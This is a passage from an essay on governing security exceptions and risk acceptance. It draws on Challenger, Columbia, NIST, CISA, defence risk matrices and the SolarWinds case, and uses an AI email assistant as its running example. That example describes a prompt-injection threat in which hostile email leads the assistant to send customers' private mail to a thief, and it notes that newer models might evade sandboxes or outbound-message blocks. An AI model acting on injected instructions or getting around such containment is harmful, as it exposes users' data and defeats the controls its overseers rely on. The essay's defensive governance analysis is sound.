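The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this kind of drift the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen trouble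 with the seals on earlier flights. They added a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. They compared each new sign with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original standard. Each step was small, and NASA did not notice how far it had moved from that standard. The email company could do the same with its volunteers. If it renews the exception at 600 accounts, then at 750 and then at 1,000, it has doubled the original 500 without any renewal looking like a large change.

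Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had together come to see the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong", a phrase Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes from the book. She was disputing the simpler explanation that managers under schedule and budget pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers, which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* attributes to the official commission and the press.

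This explanation may excuse individuals too readily. Psych Safety's *The Dark Side of Organizations* makes a related criticism of Vaughan's 1999 review article, saying that it synthesises rather than tests and can underplay people's own agency. Vaughan also had the benefit of hindsight, because she studied a case that had ended in disaster. Organisations live with many small deviations that never hurt anyone, and they cannot use the concept to predict which deviations will cause harm. Columbia, the apparent second case, is not an independent test because the Board used Vaughan's idea to analyse it.

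Approvers can still use the idea by comparing each renewal with the original requirement and the first approval. NASA asked for this after the Columbia accident, telling every part of the shuttle programme to check that small increases in risk had not crept in over the years, and to re-examine any item that kept departing from its design or was getting worse. It also pointed out that if several waivers of the same requirement all had sound engineering reasons, the requirement might need revising.

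### Ending on an event

An exception needs more than an expiry date when the risk can change suddenly. At an AI company, at least three events should end an exception early or require a new decision.

An exception may need another review when a more capable model replaces the old one, because the approver accepted the risk of the old model and has no evidence about the new one. Engineers can make this change without altering anything the customer sees. A sandbox that contained the old model may fail to contain its replacement. The new model might be better at ignoring instructions hidden in email, but it might also be better at finding a way around a block on outgoing messages.

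A new tool or data source can also make an exception riskier. If the email assistant gains access to customers' shared files, an attacker who controls it can steal contracts as well as mail. If the assistant gains a web browser, it can read hostile pages and perhaps send data out through them. The 500 accounts and the end date haven't changed, but the possible loss is now greater than the approver agreed to tolerate.

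The last is the failure of a compensating control. If the email company's block on mail to strangers fails its hourly test, staff switch off sending. The old approval should not automatically resume once engineers have repaired the block, because the approver signed on the understanding that the block worked and needs to know why it failed.

These triggers work best when software enforces them. The register entry can name the model version, tools and data sources, and the server can apply the exception only to those. But if every minor update cancels every exception, teams will soon ask for entries vague enough to cover all versions. A company could instead cancel exceptions automatically for a new model or tool, and rerun the attack tests for smaller updates. The exception would then end if the updated model tried to email strangers more often than the old one did in April, or if even one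 message got through.

The date remains necessary, because people can miss an event or disagree about whether it counts.

### Limits in use

Published limits range from days to a year. Some apply to exceptions, while others set deadlines for organisations to fix known flaws, which in effect means tolerating those flaws until then.

| Where the limit applies | Longest period | What happens at the end |
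|---|---|---|
| Exceptions at Kean University | 12 months | The exception ends |
| Substitute controls for payment-card rules | One year between assessments | An assessor examines the substitute again |
| Known weaknesses at CMS | 15, 30, 90 or 365 days, by severity | The entry changes to "Delayed" and the team explains why |
| Software flaws at US federal agencies, under CISA's 2026 directive | 3 to 60 days, or the next major upgrade | The agency must have fixed the flaw |
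| Cloud services that miss FedRAMP's new rules | 90 days | FedRAMP revokes the certification |

A yearly review suits a university server that hardly changes, but a year is a long time for an AI product, whose maker may replace the model several times in that period. Ninety days is a more plausible upper limit for serious exceptions involving AI products, though the only reason for that exact number is that it fits a business quarter.

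The federal directive draws finer distinctions than the other schemes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued it in June, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack on those who haven't installed it. The deadline depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control. If a flaw meets all four conditions, a federal agency has three days to fix it and must also check for a break-in. The deadline can shift as the facts change, for example when an agency takes the machine off the internet (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

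At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

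A deadline alone does not ensure that a flaw gets fixed. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the older federal directive set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them. The directive bound only federal agencies, but the 26% figure covers organisations in general, so it cannot show how well the deadlines worked.

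FedRAMP (2026) makes its new rules on handling software flaws mandatory for cloud services from 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't ready by then may keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, with notice to all federal agencies. If it still isn't ready, it loses the certification. FedRAMP had planned to let providers wait until January 2028, but it shortened the grace period after CISA issued the directive.

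### Making exceptions scarce

Google's *error budgets* limit exceptions by number instead of by time. An error budget is the number of failures that a service's reliability target permits. In Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that must succeed 99.9% of the time and receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more often, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target.

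Sometimes a company wants to release a feature despite a freeze, perhaps for a major conference. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override the freeze. They say using it should be burdensome. The company treats each use as a failure and holds a postmortem, a written analysis of its cause and how to avoid another.

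The email company could give its head of product two such tokens a year for launches that security opposes. With only two, the head of product would have to decide which launches matter most, which is hard for an approver who sees one request at a time. The limit might also tempt teams to call their launches something else. Google's book on running its services describes developers who respond to launch reviews by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

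Tokens suit reliability better than security. A team can count failed requests within minutes, and an overspent error budget recovers after a few good weeks. But a theft of mail or model weights may go unnoticed for months, and later good behaviour can't undo it. Tokens also limit only the number of exceptions, not how much risk each one carries, so a company could stay within its two tokens a year and still make one ruinous decision. It should still assess the risk of each exception and set an end date for it.

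The policy behind the tokens also needs a review date. Thurgood's example, approved in February 2018, was due for review the following February. On the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering, Alex Bramley of Google recommended reviewing reliability targets at least once a year, even when they seem fine, and after any massive outage.

### Do short limits produce rubber stamps?

Short limits may lead approvers to sign renewals without much thought. If a company grants 12 exceptions a month and each is really needed for 18 months, the register will hold 216 exceptions even with a three-month limit. But approvers will have to make 72 decisions a month instead of the 12 they would make with an 18-month limit, because 60 renewals are added to the 12 new requests. Someone with 60 renewals and no new information will probably sign them all. The record then gives a false impression of scrutiny,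 which is arguably worse than granting a single 18-month exception.

The shuttle programme had this problem in addition to its neglected waivers. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam struck a booster rocket. Managers at the next readiness review justified flying again by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody discussed the strike at the review for Columbia's last flight. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission management team looked up the earlier reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described that reasoning as rubber-stamped. NASA already held these reviews before every flight, so holding them more often would not have helped.

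The objection is a good reason to match each exception's time limit to the work needed. An exception can last 18 months if the work takes that long, provided that it has interim tasks with due dates, automatic tests of its compensating controls, and events that end it early. Approvers can then keep the shortest limits for the few exceptions that could do the most harm, much as CISA does with software flaws.

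Renewal requests should also include new information. If the confirmation screen is late, Ruth Hale should see which task was delayed, new results from the attack tests and the risk over the whole period since 4 May, rather than the April form with only the date changed. Security can check how approvers use this information by counting the renewals they refuse, shorten or make stricter. If they have granted several hundred unchanged, either the time limits are too short or nobody is reading the requests.

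Some exceptions will still come up for renewal repeatedly. After a second renewal, the next request should go to someone senior enough to fund the fix or cancel the product, and that person should not grant a third extension on the same terms.

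## Who should accept the risk that remains?

The person who accepts a risk should control the money that could reduce it, gain from the launch and be able to stop the launch. The security team should advise that person but not own the risk. At the email company, Ruth Hale, the vice-president for consumer products, meets all three conditions. The security chief can describe the danger better than she can, but doesn't set the product's budget or launch date.

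### Information, incentive and authority

Accepting a risk means weighing a possible loss against a gain, and at first nobody at the email company knows both. The security engineer knows how a thief could use the assistant to steal mail, but not how many customers and how much advertising money a three-week delay would lose. The product team knows those losses but has only a vague idea of the attack. Someone has to hear from both, and it is usually easier to explain one attack to an executive than to teach a security engineer the company's finances.

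Security and product teams would probably decide differently even with the same information. Security staff get little credit when a launch goes well and much of the blame when thieves get in, so they have a reason to refuse exceptions. A product team with a launch date to meet has a reason to grant them. An executive who answers for the product's results over several years gains from the launch but also bears at least part of the loss from a breach. If the security chief accepts the risk instead, the product team can stop thinking about it.

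A signature also means little if the person signing had no alternative. Hale can pay for more engineers, postpone the launch or cancel it. A security chief who can do none of these would only be recording other people's decision. This authority still matters after the launch, because an accepted risk can grow and its owner may have to spend money on it or switch the product off.

A product manager may gain from a launch but be unable to delay it, while a finance chief can withhold money but may know little about the product. The chief executive meets every condition but can't study every exception in a large company. The best signatory is therefore usually the most junior person who meets all three conditions. For the largest risks, that may well be the chief executive. OpenAI's rules have its chief executive accept residual risk.

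### The federal authorizing official

US federal agencies use a detailed version of this arrangement. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), only an *authorizing official*, a senior official or executive who formally takes responsibility for operating a system, may accept that system's security risk. Authorizing officials typically oversee the system's budget or run the operations that depend on it. They may not also be the system's owner, who runs it day to day. At the email company, the head of product would be the owner and Hale the authorizing official.

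The owner assembles an *authorization package* for the official. It contains the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls, the assessment reports on how well those controls work, a plan of action and milestones for fixing the remaining weaknesses, and an executive summary. An owner who disagrees with an assessor can add a rebuttal, but the assessor's finding stays unchanged.

The official then analyses the risk with the agency's senior information security officer and decides which weaknesses need fixing first. Before making a final decision, the official consults the agency's *risk executive*, a person or group that looks at risk across the organisation.

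The official can grant or deny three kinds of permission. An *authorization to operate* lets the agency run the system, and an *authorization to use* covers a system or service from an outside provider. A *common control authorization* covers a protection that several systems share, such as a central login service. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces a related NIST requirement, says the official must authorize a system before it begins operating.

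The decision sets out the permission's terms and conditions and its end date. An agency with good enough continuous monitoring may replace the end date with a schedule of reviews. Hale's approval has the same parts. It allows the assistant to send mail for 500 listed accounts until 25 May, with the compensating controls running.

An authorizing official may appoint a representative to gather evidence, question the assessors and coordinate the work. The agency's security officer can fill that role. But the representative can't make the final decision or sign the document that accepts the risk. Without this rule, a busy executive could have the form signed by a deputy who has no power to delay the launch. The executive could still sign without reading the package, and the rule can cause delays. If Hale is on holiday, the company has to reach her, ask someone more senior or wait.

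Under NIST's arrangement, a deficiency no longer needs an entry in the plan of action once an official accepts it, so there may be nobody whose job is to fix it. It stays in the assessment reports, and the agency monitors it for changes in risk. Washington State University requires a plan for every exception, which seems safer for temporary ones. NIST also lets the authorizing official decide how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. An official who is keen to launch has a reason to settle for a friendly assessor, so a company would do better to let someone else choose.

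Agencies also differ on who holds the role. At CMS, the Medicare agency, it is the chief information officer. An official who sees many systems can compare their risks, but may feel the benefits of any one system less than the people who run the programme it serves.

### Severity, probability and rank

US defence programmes choose who signs for a risk according to its size. The method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in weapons and other military systems. Engineers usually call it MIL-STD-882E, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version as current. Engineers rate how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, then look up the combination in a matrix. This version of the matrix comes from slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

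| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth row, "Eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether.

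The matrix determines who must decide whether to accept a risk. The standard defines *acceptable risk* as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Even a frequent, catastrophic risk can be acceptable in this sense if a senior enough official agrees to it.

*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a separate Department of Defense document, specifies who may accept each level of risk. A program manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks need someone at the level of a program executive officer, who typically oversees several programs. High risks go to the acquisition executive of the military service or agency, or of the whole department. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the system's users must formally agree.

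The acceptance must come before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, because a signature collected after a test can't protect anyone who took part in it. According to NDIA, this requirement has been department policy since 7 March 2007.

The matrix's scale was designed for weapons accidents, so the email company has to define the severity and probability levels for stolen mail. Suppose it counts a loss of at least $10 million as catastrophic, at least $1 million as critical, at least $100,000 as marginal and anything smaller as negligible. It calls a chance of at least 1 in 10 frequent, at least 1 in 100 probable, at least 1 in 1,000 occasional and at least 1 in a million remote. The chief executive signs for high risks, a vice-president for serious ones and a product manager for the rest. Some of the estimates below come from the security team's earlier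 assessment, and the others are invented for this comparison.

| What could happen in the first three weeks | Chance | Loss | Level | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted launch: a thief reaches five mailboxes | 1 in 20 (probable) | $100,000 (marginal) | Serious | Vice-president |
| Restricted launch: a thief reaches all 500 | 1 in 2,000 (remote) | $10 million (catastrophic) | Serious | Vice-president |
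| Launch to everyone without the confirmation screen: a thief reaches 100 mailboxes | 1 in 4 (frequent) | $2 million (critical) | High | Chief executive |
| Launch to everyone with the screen: a thief reaches two mailboxes | 1 in 500 (occasional) | $40,000 (negligible) | Low | Product manager |

Hale is therefore senior enough to approve the restricted launch but not the full one. But under the military rule, the April record would be incomplete because nobody signed on behalf of the customers.

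Small changes in the estimates can change who can accept the risk. If the security team expected a thief to reach four mailboxes instead of five, the likely loss would be $80,000. The risk would drop to medium, and a product manager could accept it. The company should therefore rate several scenarios and use the highest level. Here, a scenario in which the thief steals all 500 mailboxes would still send the request to Hale.

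A team could also lower the risk level by dividing the period into shorter exceptions. A 1 in 20 chance over three weeks is about 1 in 420 per day. If the head of product asked for 21 one-day exceptions, the five-mailbox theft would count as occasional and marginal in each, which is only a medium risk. The risk level therefore has to cover the whole time the company expects to go without the screen.

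A risk matrix designed for accidents also fits attacks imperfectly, because an attack can become more likely once people learn of a weakness. A thief who hears that an assistant sends email without confirmation may try to exploit it the same day. Approvers should trust the probability estimates less than the severity estimates, and be slow to let a low probability offset a catastrophic loss.

### New York's two signatures

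New York's Department of Financial Services does let a firm's chief information security officer (CISO) approve a substitute for a required control. Its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other firms, 23 NYCRR 500, requires multi-factor authentication, a login that takes more than a password. A firm may use a substitute that is "reasonably equivalent or more secure" if its CISO approves it in writing and the firm reviews it at least once a year, according to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) points out that a firm without a CISO does not have this option.

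This mostly fits the separation between adviser and owner. A security chief is the right person to judge whether one control protects as well as another, because that is a technical question. If the substitute does protect as well, it leaves no extra risk for an executive to accept. The email company's security chief couldn't honestly call the restricted launch equivalent. But if managers can get an exception only when the security chief finds the substitute equivalent, they have a strong reason to press for that finding.

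Each year the firm also files a statement with the regulator, signed by the security chief and the highest-ranking executive. The statement either certifies that the firm materially complied with the rule or acknowledges that it did not. An acknowledgment lists every section the firm failed to meet, describes the failure, and either gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that it is fixed. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under the earlier version of the rule, a firm couldn't certify compliance if it had found any shortfall, however minor. The word "materially" now leaves more room for judgement, and JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that a firm may be able to certify even after a violation.

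The top executive's signature covers the firm's overall compliance for the year, so it isn't a decision about any particular substitute. But it gives the executive a reason to ask the security chief which substitutes the firm relies on before they both sign.

### Can an executive understand the risk?

Hale might sign without understanding what a thief could do. NIST encourages further discussion with the assessor and the system's owner until the official thoroughly understands the risk. New York requires senior officers to know enough to oversee their firm's cybersecurity programme, according to Alston & Bird (2023). Neither measure guarantees that an executive will understand a particular attack on a particular product.

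A plain-language summary helps more. For the restricted launch, the security team could write:

> For three weeks, someone who has broken into the email account of a customer's friend could make our assistant send them that customer's private mail. We think there is a 1 in 20 chance that this will happen. It would probably expose five customers and cost us $100,000. At worst it would expose all 500 and cost $10 million. We would find out only after the assistant had sent the mail. If we wait three weeks, most of this risk goes away.

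Hale then explains the risk back to the security engineer in her own words, and the engineer corrects any mistakes. If she still gets it wrong after a second try, she shouldn't sign, and the company should narrow the launch until she can understand what could go wrong. Security should write the summary, and the product team can attach a reply, as a system's owner can under the federal procedure.

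A page of text won't give Hale an engineer's judgement about whether 1 in 20 is a sensible estimate. But executives routinely accept legal and financial risks on specialists' advice, and nobody suggests that the company's lawyers should decide which contracts it signs. If Hale doubts the estimate, she can ask a second specialist to check it.

### When small risks add up

A more serious weakness of signing by rank is that several people can each accept a small risk without anyone accepting the total. Suppose product managers at the email company have signed 36 exceptions, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a theft that would cost $80,000. The matrix rates each one as probable and negligible, which makes it a medium risk that no executive has to see.

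If the 36 possible thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 52%. But the same block on outgoing mail may protect against all of them. If the 1 in 50 is the chance that this block fails, a single failure would allow all 36 thefts at once, at a cost of about $2.9 million. That is a probable, critical risk, which the matrix rates as high. Only the chief executive, who does not know about it, may accept it.

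NIST acknowledges in a footnote that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and may not fully understand the risks they create for the whole organisation. It therefore has officials consult a risk executive, which can be a person or a group, before they sign and report their decisions afterwards, so that someone can consider the decisions together. Washington State University likewise sends a university-wide risk programme the risk assessments for its exceptions.

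A central list of accepted risks helps only if it includes the small ones. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) requires one of the service's centres to keep a database of accepted high and serious risks that safety staff elsewhere in the Air Force can view. A database like this is useful for spotting a cluster of large risks, but it would leave out the email company's 36 medium ones.

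A company could add an *aggregate limit*, a cap on the total loss that any single failure could cause through exceptions signed at one level. If the email company set this at $500,000 for product managers, together they could sign six of the $80,000 exceptions that rely on the mail block. The seventh would bring the total to $560,000, so it would go to a vice-president even though it is no larger than the others. This works only if the register records which shared controls each exception depends on. People will miss some of those connections, so the limit should probably be lower than the loss the company thinks it could bear.

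### When the security chief signs

Many security chiefs expect to take the blame for decisions they didn't control. A survey by the security company Panaseer found that 65% of security leaders feared blame for a major breach, according to TechRadar's *CISOs fear getting the blame for mega data breaches*. Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible CEO of Crisis* argues that organisations often give the security chief responsibility without enough influence, and judge the role by whether incidents happen rather than by how well the company prepared. Both companies sell security products, and fear of blame doesn't show how often security chiefs are blamed. Still, a chief who signs for risks that only product executives can reduce has good reason to worry, especially if the signature brings personal liability.

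Erik Avakian of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, quoted by longform.social, says boards must decide "what the CISO [chief information security officer] truly owns versus what they influence". Deloitte argues that AI makes this more pressing because security chiefs now have to work on decisions that belong to other executives. It recommends clear decision rights and named owners.

But if security owns none of the risk, product teams may find it easy to ignore. In KPMG's 2026 survey report, Michael Isensee, who leads the firm's US cybersecurity practice, says that many companies still see the security chief as someone who blocks business, and projects then go ahead without the chief. Giving the chief the power to accept or refuse every risk might make this worse, because every delay would look like the chief's doing. A launch gate that requires security's advice, but not its agreement,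 addresses the problem more directly.

The security chief can still sign a narrower statement. At the email company, the chief could certify that the assessment covers the known attacks and that the compensating controls passed their tests on 28 April. The chief should answer for those claims if they turn out to be careless or false, while Hale answers for deciding that the remaining risk was worth taking.

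The drawback of this division is that an adviser who doesn't have to live with the delay can object to everything, and executives will eventually stop listening. The company can discourage blanket objections by comparing the security team's past risk estimates with what happened. A year's records won't reveal much about rare disasters, but they may show whether the team rates every request as serious.

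### Harm to people who didn't sign

The argument from incentives assumes that the person who gains from a launch also bears the harm if it goes wrong, which is often only partly true. The security team's estimate of $20,000 a mailbox covers only the email company's own costs. It leaves out the embarrassment of a customer whose medical letters are stolen, and the harm to the customer's correspondents, who never chose to use the assistant but whose letters may be in the same mailbox. If Hale weighs only the company's costs against its profits, she will accept too much risk.

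The company can correct some of this by basing severity ratings on the number of people harmed as well as the cost. It might rate the theft of 500 people's private mail as catastrophic even if compensating them would be cheap. It could also hold back part of an executive's launch bonus until some months after the exception closes, though a theft may go undiscovered for longer than that.

A second signature provides another check. The military's user representative is a useful model because that person speaks for the people who will face the hazard. At the email company, the head of privacy could fill the role, if their pay doesn't depend on the launch. They might insist that the 500 volunteers know the assistant can send mail without asking them. If the head of privacy refused to sign, the decision would go to the chief executive with both views attached.

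Two signatures can also weaken accountability if each person assumes that the other has checked. The form should therefore give each person a different statement to sign. Hale confirms that the launch is worth the remaining risk, and the head of privacy confirms that the company has told customers about the risk and has counted the harm to them fairly.

The head of privacy still works for the company, and no one represents the people who correspond with its customers. Getting more people inside the company to sign doesn't mean those correspondents have consented, and some risks to outsiders are too serious for any executive to accept.

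## What does an executive's signature change?

A signature makes it easier to establish after a failure who accepted a risk and what they knew. There is less evidence that signing makes executives more careful. Refusing to sign gives an executive limited protection, because regulators can hold them responsible for poor security without a signed acceptance.

### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

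Psychologists define *accountability* as the expectation that you will have to justify what you decide. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending their choice.

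By this standard, Ruth Hale signs too late. When she approves the email assistant's exception on 30 April, the company has already advertised a 4 May launch, and she presumably knows what the chief executive hopes she will decide. The company could instead tell her at the start of the project that she will have to explain any exception to a board member who has taken no position on the launch. This is an inference from experiments in which most participants had little at stake, so it may not apply to a vice-president whose bonus is at stake.

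Lerner and Tetlock also compared people who had to answer for how they decided with people who had to answer for the result. Judging people on process generally produced more even-handed thinking, while judging them on outcomes could make them cling to a failing plan. When failures are rare, outcomes also reveal little about how carefully someone decided. If the security team is right that the chance of theft is 1 in 20, an approver who never read the form would still see no theft 19 times out of 20.

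Judging approvers on their decision process also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which this kind of accountability improved judgement on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately towards the answer, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Many security decisions are closer to the complex kind, so an approver could review each exception form carefully and still miss a dangerous combination.

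*Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies, rather than students, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes favoured information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to over the most objectively accurate information. An executive who expects questions only from the head of sales may well do the same.

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) concluded that accountability is "no panacea" for poor analysis and called for controlled field trials of any reform. Tetlock co-wrote the relevant chapter, so it isn't independent support for the 1999 review.

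### The signing-first result

For some years, people seemed to be more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported this effect in 2012, based on two laboratory experiments and a field experiment. In the field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed first reported driving more, which could raise their premiums.

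*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies that failed to reproduce the original laboratory findings, and all five original authors co-wrote it. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Among other oddities, customers in the data were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the original paper on 13 September 2021, according to *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), a note by one of the five original authors.

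A company therefore has no reason to expect that moving the signature box will make risk estimates more honest. These failed replications leave largely open whether signing is better than not signing, because they mostly tested where people sign. The direct repeat of the first laboratory experiment had no group that didn't sign.

### Certified accounts and named bankers

Executives have signed for financial risks on a much larger scale. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. The effect of the signatures is hard to isolate because the same law also changed how companies test their internal controls and how auditors work. Hirtle (2006) found that bank shares rose around the first certifications, while Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant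 share price reaction in a wider group of companies. Neither study measured whether executives had become more careful.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, gives each senior manager a written list of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to meet them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation. About 95% said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though they had an obvious reason to give their own regulator a positive answer.

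One enforcement case resembles the email company's situation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. Before the move, the supplier had confirmed to Abarca in writing that it was ready. The PRA found that he should have questioned this confirmation, because parts of it described work the supplier expected to finish, not work it had finished. Getting the confirmation did not fulfil his own duty. Hale would be in a similar position if she approved the launch because an engineer had written that the block on outgoing mail "will be tested".

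### The Challenger sign-off

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast, NASA held a telephone conference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Thiokol's engineers, especially Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued that cold would stiffen the boosters' O-ring seals. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past a seal. Thiokol recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F.

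NASA's managers attacked the reasoning, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line but took about half an hour, during which Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote.

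NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, was the natural person to sign it. He refused, and told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

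The fax acknowledged that the seals would be about 20 degrees colder than on the earlier cold flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seal, and that more gas might get past them. It called this an "engineering assessment" and still recommended launching. It did not mention that the engineers had opposed the launch, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument.

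NASA asked for the signature too late to make anyone reconsider. Thiokol's managers had already made up their minds and knew which answer their customer wanted, so the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock later identified were absent. If Diane Vaughan is right that the managers had come to see damaged seals as normal, Kilminster may have sincerely believed what he signed, and signing it would not have corrected his mistake. McDonald's refusal to sign was the most useful warning, but NASA could get around it by finding someone else. To prevent this at the email company, only the chief executive should be able to overrule Hale if she declines to sign.

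The page was useful after the accident because it gave the presidential commission a dated, signed recommendation. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging and against the views of its own engineers. But it had to learn about those views from testimony, much of it McDonald's. Thiokol later gave up $10 million in fees without accepting legal liability.

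McDonald's refusal did not protect him at first. After he and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol moved both away from their normal work. Members of Congress objected, and Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the failed joint. Boisjoly left the company.

### The SolarWinds risk acceptance form

A signed acceptance can also come up in a case against the executive who handles it. SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020 it disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in its main product, Orion, and that the company had delivered the code to thousands of customers. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

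The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes how SolarWinds used Risk Acceptance Forms for risks outside its normal guidelines. Brown was one of a small group who could approve them. In September 2020 an engineering manager submitted a form asking Brown and others to accept "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform". The stated reason was that new security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve" them. The complaint does not say whether anyone signed.

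The form had two serious weaknesses, if the SEC described it correctly. It covered all of a product's old problems together, so nobody could test whether the accepted risk had grown. It also asked the head of security to accept a risk caused by a shortage of engineers in another department. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had no process for deciding when a product had too many accepted risks for the company to keep selling it. An aggregate limit is meant to fill that gap.

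The same complaint describes a risk that the company apparently tolerated without ever deciding to. In June 2018 a network engineer warned that people could reach the company's internal network from unmanaged personal devices. He proposed restricting such devices, met resistance, and warned again in August. A manager forwarded his emails and presentation to Brown. According to the SEC, the company neither closed the gap nor added compensating controls, and attackers came in through it in January 2019. A year later, the manager sent Brown the presentation again and remarked that the advice had not got "any traction". Nobody had to sign an acceptance of the risk, so nobody had to choose between fixing the gap and defending it, and there was no expiry date to prompt a review.

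SolarWinds called the charges "unfounded", and Brown's lawyer told The Record that his client had worked with "diligence, integrity, and distinction". In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, leaving only claims that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was materially false (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC dropped those claims against both defendants in November 2025 and gave up the right to bring them again, so no court decided whether they were true.

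The SEC's claims about the website statement survived longest because they concerned what the company had told outsiders about its security. The SEC alleged, for example, that a January 2018 email contained an admission that the company did not do some of what the statement described. A company can reduce this risk by checking its exception register against its public promises. If the email company's website says the assistant never sends mail without approval, the company has to change that sentence before 4 May or postpone the launch.

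Brown had also signed internal certificates that, according to the SEC, confirmed all security weaknesses had been disclosed to the executives responsible for the company's filings. Signing such a broad assurance is riskier than signing for one described risk, because any undisclosed weakness makes the assurance false.

### Uber and Drizly

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is probably the best-known security executive to face criminal charges. In 2016 hackers took data about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating the company's security. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report flaws. It also had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

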